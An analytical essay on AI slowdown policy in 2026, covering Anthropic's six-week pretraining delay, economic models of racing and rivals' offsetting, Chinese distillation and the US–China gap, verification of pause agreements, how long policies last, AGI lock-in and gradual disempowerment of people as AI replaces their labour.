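Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an essay by a software developer, makes the fullest case that Anthropic's delay was mostly publicity. The company described the delay to investors as a risk before its shares were listed, and Amodei presented it to the public as a safety measure eleven days after the listing. Nobody outside the company can check either the original start date or the new one. Anthropic also kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 coming out ten days after the September essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the listing.

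Anthropic probably did move something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, as the same essay accepts. The timing also only partly fits the theory, since a company that wanted to profit from the announcement would have done better to make it before selling $81 billion of shares.

A second suspicion is that slowing down saves money. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the software company Savvi AI, says in PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models, so AI companies can earn more by selling what they have than by spending billions on training. The National argues that businesses would lose little from a slowdown, because most are far from using everything their current models can do.

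But a long pause would clearly be expensive for Anthropic. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The company has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay whatever happens to its business. Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that it needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Mikhailov could still be right that many customers don't need the best model, since a new model isn't always a frontier model.

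A six-week pretraining delay is a much smaller sacrifice, particularly since Anthropic's smaller experiments continue. Amodei concedes that these will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the company's core plan is to use AI to speed up AI research, and that it won't adopt most pacing measures unless the whole industry does. The pretraining delay is a small exception to that reading.

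Critics also suspect that the companies want rules that would burden their rivals. Mikhailov expects a slowdown to invite regulation of cheaper Chinese models and models that anyone can download. Economist Alex Tabarrok replies that companies usually capture regulation slowly and in private, whereas the argument over AI is public. But Anthropic had been privately promoting a draft bill in Congress, which someone leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, and Anthropic promised after the leak to revise that part.

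The leak is good evidence that Anthropic asked for less in private than Amodei asks for in public. It gives little reason to think the company wanted to crush smaller competitors, because a power that officials could rarely use would burden hardly anyone.

### Whether frontier progress slowed

The restraints had not visibly slowed frontier AI by early December 2026. The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. This rise of about 16 points a year is slightly faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from September 2024 onwards. Astra came out after OpenAI's August pause but before the later restraints. METR's data on Anthropic, which run to late October, show progress accelerating.

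The Washington Post found that OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slowdown, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. In November OpenAI released Astra 6.2, about two months after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and Google's Gemini Neon was also out by then. thezvi's *AI #196* mentions both new models and reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers posed in 1859.

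Delays this short would be hard to detect in any case. OpenAI's two pauses lasted 25 days in total. Even if they had stopped all progress at the frontier, they would have lowered Epoch AI's index by only about one point, and a six-week halt would lower it by just under two. The index moves only when companies release new models, so gaps that small are easy to miss.

Faster research can also hide a real delay. A company working at twice last year's speed could stop completely for six weeks in half a year and still make as much progress as it did in 40 weeks last year. At 1.3 times last year's speed, the low end of METR's range, it would make 26 weeks' progress, the same as in half a year at the old speed without stopping. Anthropic's pretraining delay can't have affected any public score yet, because a model that begins pretraining in January will take months to reach customers.

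## Whether rivals cancel out one actor's restraint

Even when a company does slow down, a rival may provide the same capability at nearly the same time. How much rivals offset the slowdown depends on how long the delay is, how close they are and how much they rely on the company that slows. People who argue about slowing down often treat the offset as fixed.

### One company's delay, and three

Suppose three companies are on course to reach a dangerous capability at months 0, 1 and 3. If only the leader delays by six weeks, the second company still gets there at month 1, so the capability arrives just one month later than it would have. The second company has cancelled a little over a quarter of the leader's delay. If all three companies delay by six weeks, the capability arrives the full six weeks later.

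| Companies that delay | Postponement from a six-week delay | Postponement from a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| The leader | 1 month | 1 month |
| The leader and the second company | 6 weeks | 3 months |
| All three | 6 weeks | 6 months |

A leader acting alone can't postpone the capability by more than its lead, however long it waits. But a short delay doesn't require every company to take part. Two of these companies can achieve a full six-week delay without the third, which is too far behind to reach the capability before them. If they try to delay for six months and the third company refuses to join, they achieve only half the delay.

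Amodei, quoted by WPXI, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's six-week delay could therefore postpone the frontier by the full six weeks if Anthropic is well ahead, or not at all if it isn't ahead. In the example, a leader that delays by six weeks also lets the second company get the capability first, and that company may be less careful with it.

### The race to the precipice

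The companies in that example keep to their own dates whatever the others do, but a real company that fears losing might cut its safety work to go faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this behavior that economists still use as a starting point.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a weaker team can still win by skipping precautions. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and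 at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens one time in n. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n),

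or at complete safety if this comes to 1 or more. Extra teams and extra enmity both make the race more dangerous. A larger μ makes it safer, because skill then decides the race and skipping precautions gains a team little.

With μ set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
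|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities. A team that learns it is behind has reason to gamble, and two teams that learn they are level have reason to keep cutting corners to get ahead. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that researchers were close to total ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Today's companies constantly test their own models and can see their rivals' scores, so they are much closer to knowing where every team stands.

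A later paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, narrows the warning about information. It points out that teams may also discover they are far apart, and then compete less. It finds that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races, where a small lead makes victory very likely. In less decisive races, public knowledge makes everyone better off.

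Under the assumptions of Armstrong and colleagues, one team can lower the chance of disaster by openly committing to complete safety, though they don't consider this case themselves. Two teams with full enmity and no knowledge of capabilities start with a 50% chance of disaster. If one team made the commitment and its rival ignored it, the chance would fall only to 44%, because the rival would win seven times in eight. But the rival's best reply is to raise its own safety from 0.5 to about 0.82, since it can now win without taking such large risks. The chance of disaster then falls to about 12%. The committed team wins less often, one time in three instead of one in two, but its chance of building an AI that works rises from 25% to 33%.

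In this model, one team's caution makes its rival more cautious too, so the offset is strongly negative, meaning that the rival's response adds to the first team's restraint. This works only if the rival believes the team's commitment to caution, and the cautious team's investors may not accept losing two races in three. The model also leaves out timing, so a team in it can make the technology safer or more dangerous but can't delay it.

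### How rivals respond to a slower company

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three equal companies that decide how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. In the model, when all three race, each devotes 50% of its computing power to capability, and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that set this share at the level best for the three jointly would cut the risk to 6%. If only one company adopted that level, the risk would be 57%, and its restraint would achieve about 27% of the common rule's benefit.

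The rivals in the model don't speed up, although the offset sounds very high. They cut their own research from 50% to 35% of computing power. If they had ignored the first company's restraint, the same formula would give a risk of about 61%. One company's restraint achieves little mainly because two others are still racing, not because they undo its effect.

The 75% comes from an AI Futures Project scenario, and Gan doesn't present it as an estimate. Even the direction of rivals' response is uncertain. If the prize were smaller compared with what every surviving company keeps, rivals would react to a small slowdown by speeding up.

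Rivals may also hold back out of self-interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady pace. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms face a growing risk of a disaster that would end their profits. The firms race if the danger is low and hold back without any government making them if it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either pattern can sustain itself. But even in the cooperative pattern, the firm that is behind races until it catches up, so a leader that pauses should expect to lose its lead, even to a rival that is willing to pause later.

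People playing a simplified race also react to each other. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind with a higher immediate payoff. They chose unsafe development partly because of what their opponent did and because they feared falling behind, not just because they liked risk. A company's managers have far more at stake, but if they react similarly, rivals will also offset one company's decision to speed up by speeding up themselves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a country which races makes its opponents more likely to race.

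### Followers who depend on the leader

None of these models lets a follower copy the leader, yet Chinese developers do so on a large scale. One method is distillation, training an AI model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw the practice, so it has a reason to stress the threat. But it may give up 5% to 7% of its revenue to stop the copying, which suggests that it believes its claim.

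In December 2026 the newsletter ChinaTalk analysed what would happen to Chinese AI if American companies slowed down. It estimated that China is 6 to 7 months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese developers couldn't follow American work. The analysis uses Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average, along with work by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones. Judging by how capability has grown with computing power in the past, that should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation closes about half of this gap, or 6.5 months, which leaves roughly the gap that Epoch AI observes.

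ChinaTalk prefers the cycling term "drafting" because distillation is only part of the benefit of following. A follower can also read about methods that worked, steal secrets, or wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less money. ChinaTalk doubts that much is explained by Chinese engineers getting more out of each chip, as some people suggest, because companies with more computing power can run more experiments and Chinese innovations reach American companies too.

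These figures suggest how much a limit on inputs would shorten the American lead. If a sixteenfold advantage is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. If American companies gave up half their computing power, their lead would fall from about 6.5 months to about 3. If they gave up three quarters, the lead would disappear, unless Chinese developers gained less from copying as they drew closer. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would take away a good part of the lead but probably not all of it.

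If a rule made American companies keep each new model to themselves for an extra six months, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to copy it. The gap between them might stay the same or even widen. But the rule wouldn't slow the American companies' own research.

In the example of the three companies, restraint causes a longer delay if the third company depends on the leader. Suppose the third company can reach the capability at month 3 only by copying the leader, and would otherwise need until month 6. If the first two companies delay by six months, the capability arrives six months late instead of three, because the third company slows down too, even though it never agreed to.

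The brake stops working once the follower draws level. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how long a leader could stop completely before that happened. If u is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research, then

catch-up time / lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) / u.

A leader six months ahead could stop for six months before the follower caught up if the follower copied nothing, about eight months if half of the follower's progress came from copying, and twelve if four fifths did. Gan takes the twelve-month figure from the AI Futures Project and works backwards to estimate that about four fifths of the follower's progress comes from copying, so that estimate is only as reliable as the twelve-month guess.

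ChinaTalk's figures are uncertain too, because evidence on distillation is scarce and much depends on one set of experiments by DeepSeek. The conversion from computing power to time is also rough. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with one to two years, while ChinaTalk's figures imply about 11 months.

American companies are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though it expects distillers to find ways round them. If the defences last, the American lead will grow, but Chinese developers will lose less when American companies slow down.

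Some Chinese developers regard dependence on other companies' models as a trap. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, banned its AI division from distilling them. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, citing Chinese media, reports that he thought copying could keep closing the gap with competitors but would hardly ever let ByteDance overtake them. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, denies that the gains in its Kimi K3 model came from distillation at all.

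### Estimates of the gap

Most other estimates put Chinese models about six months behind. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months and quotes David Sacks as saying six to nine. Hindustan Times reports three to six months. It also cites Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, who estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told Congress only that Chinese models were behind by "several months or more".

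The estimates differ partly because they date models differently. Epoch AI counts from public release, but American companies often use their best models internally for months first, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk estimates that accounting for this would add about two months to the gap. Test scores can also make the gap look much smaller than it is in time, because a few points near the top of a test can take many months to gain. *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, cites a performance difference of just 2.7% from Stanford's AI Index.

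Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were three to six months behind the frontier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the lag could grow to nine months, because most leading open-weight models are Chinese and their developers are losing access to chips and American models. If a company keeps a dangerous model from the public and an open-weight model can do the same things six months later, the company has given others only six more months to prepare.

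The gap seems to be widening. China gets nearly a quarter of its AI computing power from chips rented abroad and another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Institute for Progress figures in Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. New American rules threaten both sources. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's next flagship model may slip from November to early 2027 or later. If Moonshot lost all its overseas computing power, the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year. Some analysts expect Huawei's chips to fill part of the shortage by 2027.

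### The case that rivals won't slow down

China has said it won't join in. According to an opinion piece in The Brussels Times, its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's September proposal as fearmongering, and Xi Jinping did not agree to slow AI when he met Trump that month. The proposal combined pacing with tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation, so for China, accepting it would have meant agreeing to stay behind. Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst whom Sputnik quotes from the Global Times, doubts that American companies are sincere: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

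China is also adding generating capacity much faster than the United States, and its developers face less political resistance when they connect data centres to the grid. Chips are currently scarcer than power for these developers, so this advantage matters little for a delay of a few months. It could matter a great deal over several years, because plentiful electricity makes it easier to run large numbers of less efficient Chinese chips.

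Customers can move faster than developers. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, the American share of traffic fell from around 70% to about 30% in a year, according to The Brussels Times. Chinese models are far cheaper, and a long American pause would give customers another reason to switch to them, though American companies still dominate the expensive end of the market.

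Alvin Wang Graylin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, calls the idea that China would press on regardless one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries' AI. Even if Beijing refused to slow down, Chinese developers would probably slow down anyway if they had fewer new models to copy.

For a company that pauses alone, domestic rivals are a more immediate problem than Chinese ones. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang resisted the call for pacing, and OpenAI and Google have both released new models since September. These companies have far more computing power than any Chinese developer and rely much less on other American companies' models. Rivals are therefore likely to cancel out much of the effect when one American company stops for longer than its lead, and far less when all of them slow together for a few months. This favours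 a domestic rule even without an agreement with China, as ChinaTalk also argues. A pause of a year or more would probably need China to take part.

### What a verified agreement would need

An agreement reduces how much rivals offset one actor's restraint only if each side can find out in time whether the other has broken it. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes a system that would limit the computing power used in training, restrict some research, and gather AI chips into fewer places where inspectors can watch them. It recommends that governments begin by tracking chips and telling each other where their large data centres are. Nvidia's recent efforts to track its chips could help. The AI Futures Project's plan for a pause goes further. Inspectors would count chips, and training runs would take place only in audited data centres.

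Inspection can deter cheating without catching every violation. In Gan's example, cooperating is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0 and a successful secret advance 3.2. If the other side discovers the advance in time, both return to racing. Cheating is then better than cooperating only if the chance of discovery is below 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32%. But inspection that barely deters cheating would still miss about two thirds of attempts, so a government that feared even one success would want a much higher chance of discovery.

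The longer the pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to detect cheating, because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, but one that waits two years needs only 5.7. Inspectors then have to find violations about twice as quickly. Faster inspection costs more, and after about 19 months in the example, it costs more than a country gains by cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents any agreement. Gan has no evidence for the values that the countries place on each outcome, so these dates only illustrate the problem.

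Inspection also reveals secrets. A government may fear that inspectors will learn its methods or find targets for an attack, and Gan's monitoring costs don't include this risk. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, knowing that a rival is close can itself make a race more dangerous, but that model has no agreement for inspection to protect. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. A rule that made companies hold back finished models for testing could lengthen the time those models stay hidden. The rule would work better alongside pacing if evaluators could also report what companies were already using internally.

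## How long a change of course lasts

A pause that holds for 19 months, as in Gan's example, could still leave AI's long-run course where it was. Some people expect this of nearly every way of steering AI, because they think rivals, elections and new inventions keep pushing in the same direction, so later pressure undoes a change. Google's deleted pledge on weapons and Anthropic's dropped pledge to pause both fit this view. Others think early choices can become locked in, because the people who gain from a choice use their advantage to stop anyone undoing it.

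The two views differ over how the risk of reversal changes with time. A law with a constant 5% chance of repeal each year has a 60% chance of lasting ten years and less than a 1% chance of lasting a hundred. If the yearly risk starts at 5% but halves every ten years, the law has a 36% chance of lasting a hundred years and almost the same chance of lasting a thousand.

### Referendums that narrowly passed

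The best evidence on how long laws last comes from the economist Zach Freitas-Groff's *Persistence in Policy*. He tracked more than 800 state policies that Americans had voted on in referendums since 1900, all with results within 2.5 percentage points of the threshold for passing. Luck largely determines whether such a measure passes, so the measures that passed should otherwise be similar to those that failed, and a later difference between them is probably an effect of the vote. Economists call this method a regression discontinuity design.

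Narrowly passing, rather than narrowly failing, made a policy about 40 percentage points more likely to be in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later, according to *Zach Freitas-Groff*, Stanford IRISS's summary of the research. After a century, just under 80% of the policies that narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that narrowly failed. This means about half of the surviving policies would have been law anyway. Many of the policies that failed were passed within a few years or decades, but after that the gap mostly stopped narrowing.

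Freitas-Groff's explanation is that people stop paying attention. A policy reaches the ballot when interest in it is unusually high, and afterwards few people care enough to repeal it or try again. He found no sign that voters changed their minds or that policies built up their own support. Policies with large effects lasted about as long as minor ones, but policies that attracted more public interest didn't last as long. Charities that campaign for new laws have often assumed that a win adds about five years to the time a policy is in force. He thinks the true average is at least 100 years, though this estimate partly extrapolates beyond the period he could observe.

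If AI statutes behave like these policies, a close vote on one could matter for decades. The same applies to bad laws, so a statute that overrode state rules and put little in their place could stay in force long after its supporters left Congress. Freitas-Groff found a similar pattern in a smaller sample of congressional legislation, although bills that failed in that sample often passed later in a weaker form. A narrow win in Congress may therefore affect how strict an AI law is more than whether one exists.

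AI laws may also not last as long as most laws, because interest in AI is unlikely to fade soon. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law within two years. A law can also remain in force but lose much of its effect. SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, then after three years a company could match the ability that once took 10^26 operations with fewer than 4 × 10^24, and so fall outside the law. An agency could keep the threshold up to date, but a hostile administration could loosen it instead.

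### The executive order of 2023

President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, lasted less than 15 months. Among other things, it used the Defense Production Act to require companies training models with more than 10^26 computing operations to report them to the government and share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

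The AI order's short life illustrates how easily later administrations can change an executive order, a weakness described in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017). Yet presidents have revoked only about a quarter of these orders, so the AI order was unlucky as well as fragile. This low rate is weak evidence about contingency, because another president might have issued a similar order anyway.

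*Persistent Unilateral Action*, a formal model of presidential power, offers one explanation for why some orders survive. In the model, a sympathetic president's order strengthens a group that was too weak to get its way in Congress. This softens the opposition, so the policy can outlast the president who began it. Biden's reporting rule, by contrast, burdened AI companies, which gained little from it, and gave no large group a reason to defend it. The model doesn't necessarily conflict with Freitas-Groff's finding that policies don't create their own support, because an organised interest group can grow stronger while most voters forget the issue.

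Parts of the order's approach survived. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute to carry out some of the order's work, and Trump's officials renamed it in June 2025 instead of closing it. The 10^26 threshold reappeared in California's SB 53 and in the FRONTIER Act. Legislators might have chosen the same number without the order, but copying an existing threshold is easier than agreeing on a new one.

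### How AI could keep an institution's goals stable

Laws and institutions drift partly because the people who make and run them die. Their successors have different values, and nobody can ask the founders what they meant. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove these causes of drift and so let an institution pursue the same goals for an extremely long time.

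MacAskill retells their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his version, one country or alliance dominates the world and wants to preserve a constitution. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It designs all military and police AI to obey this AGI, and keeps copies of the AGI in several places. As the working versions learn and change, it can reload the original and check that they still follow the same goals. MacAskill compares this to being able to summon James Madison and Alexander Hamilton whenever a court had to interpret the American constitution. Two rival countries could enforce a treaty the same way, if each could verify that the other's military AI was loyal to the treaty.

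Copying makes digital goals far more durable than human ones. Suppose each stored copy has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted between inspections. An institution with one copy has a 1% risk of losing its goals each time. If it keeps five copies and restores whatever version the majority share, it loses its goals only if at least three are corrupted between inspections, a risk of about one in 100,000. This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently. Keeping five copies would not protect against a saboteur who reached all of them or a flaw in the original.

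A flaw in the original is the more serious difficulty. The scheme requires an AI that reliably pursues its makers' intended goals, and Hubinger has said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for achieving this with superintelligent systems. A badly specified constitution would last just as long as a good one. Even if lock-in is possible, perhaps nobody would choose it or have enough power to impose it.

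Before *AGI and Lock-in* was published, Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case that this could be the most important century in history, in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*. He called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. *AGI and Lock-in* partly fills that gap, but its argument depends on predictions about what technology will allow, and nobody can test its main claim yet.

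### MacAskill's case that early choices will persist

MacAskill uses the term "persistent path-dependence" for a broader idea than lock-in. An event has this effect if it could easily have gone otherwise, its consequences last for a good part of civilisation's future, and people can predict whether those consequences make that future better or worse.

MacAskill answers the objection that almost nothing in history has lasted in this way by comparing history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. He thinks two causes of past upheaval could end. The first is that rulers die and can't choose what the next generation will value. Long-lived or digital rulers wouldn't have to hand over power, and people who design new AI systems can choose those systems' preferences. The second is disruption from outside, such as new weapons or foreign conquest. This would fade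 if there were almost nothing left to invent, if one power dominated the world, or if defence became so much easier than attack that whoever held a resource at the start could keep it.

Rulers wouldn't need all of these technologies at once. In MacAskill's example, a world government secures its position for ten years and uses that time to make itself safe for another 20, then 40, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The risk of reversal keeps falling in this case, so the decisive moment could come well before anyone can hold power permanently.

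He also says some people apply the wash-out objection inconsistently. They make an exception for preventing an AI takeover, which they believe would matter permanently. But an AI civilisation would still be a civilisation, so they are already judging that an event this century could make all later civilisation worse. He sees no strong reason to accept that judgement but refuse to make a similar one about, for example, which country dominates after AGI arrives.

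MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value, roughly how widely the possible outcomes differ in value, will fall by about a third this century. He attributes most of the fall to causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. In *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, his summary of the essay, he puts the chance that AI begins improving explosively within ten years at over one in three. Both numbers are personal judgements, and he doesn't base the first on anything a critic could check.

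The purges he cites, by Hitler, Stalin and Pol Pot, show that rulers will try to entrench themselves, but not that they will succeed permanently. Hitler's regime lasted 12 years and Pol Pot's less than four, so the case for permanence has to rest almost entirely on technologies that don't exist yet.

A reader commenting on MacAskill's summary raised another problem: no culture could stay uniform across many star systems, because messages can't travel faster than light and societies out of contact would develop in different directions. MacAskill's mechanisms suggest a partial answer, since settlers could take a copy of the constitutional AI with them and wouldn't need regular contact to keep its goals. Even if societies did drift apart, decisions made on Earth might still determine their starting share of resources.

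Lock-in would change how to value a short-lived measure. If governments settle who controls advanced AI within the next 20 years, a law in force for only two of those years could do more than one that begins afterwards and lasts a century. Lock-in would also make mistakes more harmful, so anyone who takes it seriously has reason to favour rules that later generations can revise.

### Levers that work because institutions need people

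Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, worry more about whether people will keep the means to change course again than about whether a particular change will last. They argue that economies and states serve people reasonably well largely because they need people to function. Pay for work makes up about 60% of American national income, and consumer spending about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. As AI takes over the work, companies and states can ignore people with less harm to themselves, and those that still rely on people fall behind competitors that don't. This could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

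Strikes and resignations are the most vulnerable ways to exert influence, because they work by withholding labour that AI could supply instead. Customers lose influence more slowly, and may not notice. Most people can spend money because they earn it. Suppose households buy 70% of everything an economy produces, and AI then makes the economy five times as large while cutting their share to 20%. Households would buy over 40% more than before, but companies would earn four fifths of their revenue elsewhere, so a boycott would threaten a much smaller share of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In a worse version, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford necessities.

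Taxes give citizens influence because a government that lives on their earnings needs them to be educated, productive and willing to pay. Political scientists call a country that lives on oil or similar income a rentier state, and many argue that its rulers have less reason to listen to citizens. Taxes on AI companies might weaken citizens' influence in the same way. Governments could share that money out as a basic income, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that this would shift the burden from the economy to politics. People would depend for their living on a state that no longer relied on their earnings.

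Protest works partly because police and soldiers may refuse to suppress it. AI surveillance could break up a movement before it grew, and autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might refuse orders out of sympathy. These changes may matter more than the loss of work to AI. Rulers needed the labour of serfs and slaves for thousands of years without giving them much say, so being needed as a worker has never been enough by itself to secure political power. Governments that needed mass armies had a further reason to extend political rights.

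The right to vote doesn't depend on having a job, so elections could formally continue unchanged. But elections would give voters less control if politicians relied on AI to draft and interpret laws that no person fully understood. A government that needed its citizens less would also risk less by ignoring or restricting them.

Regulation could outlast the other ways of steering AI, since a state can block a model or stop a shipment of chips without the public's help, but it is unclear whose interests regulation would serve by then. Outside evaluators need to understand what they inspect. If AI does most of a company's research, a handful of evaluators can't follow that research without AI tools, and the best tools may come from the company they are inspecting.

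Market incentives depend on owners and courts more than on workers. As income moves from wages to capital, shareholders could even gain influence, but most people own few shares, so this influence would last mainly for a minority. Liability would continue to deter companies as long as judges enforced it and victims could afford to sue.

### Whether people would let this happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, with feedback loops that only make matters worse. Jedlička expects people to interpret what is happening and organise against it, so the course of AI might branch or reverse. He uses "social singularity" to mean a sudden break in society that people bring about because they expect very advanced AI, perhaps before such AI exists.

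The events of 2026 partly support Jedlička, since voters were restricting data centres while nearly all of them still had work. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate, but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. The means of resistance are also weakening, so resistance is likely to work much better early on than after most people have lost their bargaining power. Jedlička's mechanisms also include violent and disorderly reactions as well as useful ones.

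Property rights offer a different kind of protection, because people who own shares, land or a claim on a public fund keep an income after their work has lost its value. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but since 2016 its politicians have repeatedly paid less than the original formula would give. A claim on wealth depends on the government that enforces it, and it gives its holder little control over what the economy produces.

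Legal protections may hold up better than Kulveit and colleagues suggest. Retired people do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments rarely dare to cut their pensions. But they also have working relatives who expect to retire, an advantage that would disappear if nobody worked. The evidence from oil states is mixed. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) followed countries over many decades and found that oil and minerals generally didn't make them less democratic, though other political scientists find that oil has protected dictators since the 1970s. If AI affects democracies the way oil affected Norway, rights that people secure before AI transforms the economy have a good chance of surviving.

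AI could also strengthen citizens. An assistant that works for its user could read a thousand-page bill, prepare a lawsuit or find others with the same complaint, all of which are now too expensive for most people. Making it easier to organise would ease Olson's problem. An assistant could also warn people that they were losing influence while they still had time to respond. But companies and governments will have assistants too, with far more computing power, and citizens will mostly rent theirs from the companies they may want to challenge. Drago fears that if too many people lose their wages before developers build tools that help people work, those tools could become too expensive compared with the alternatives, as nuclear power did.
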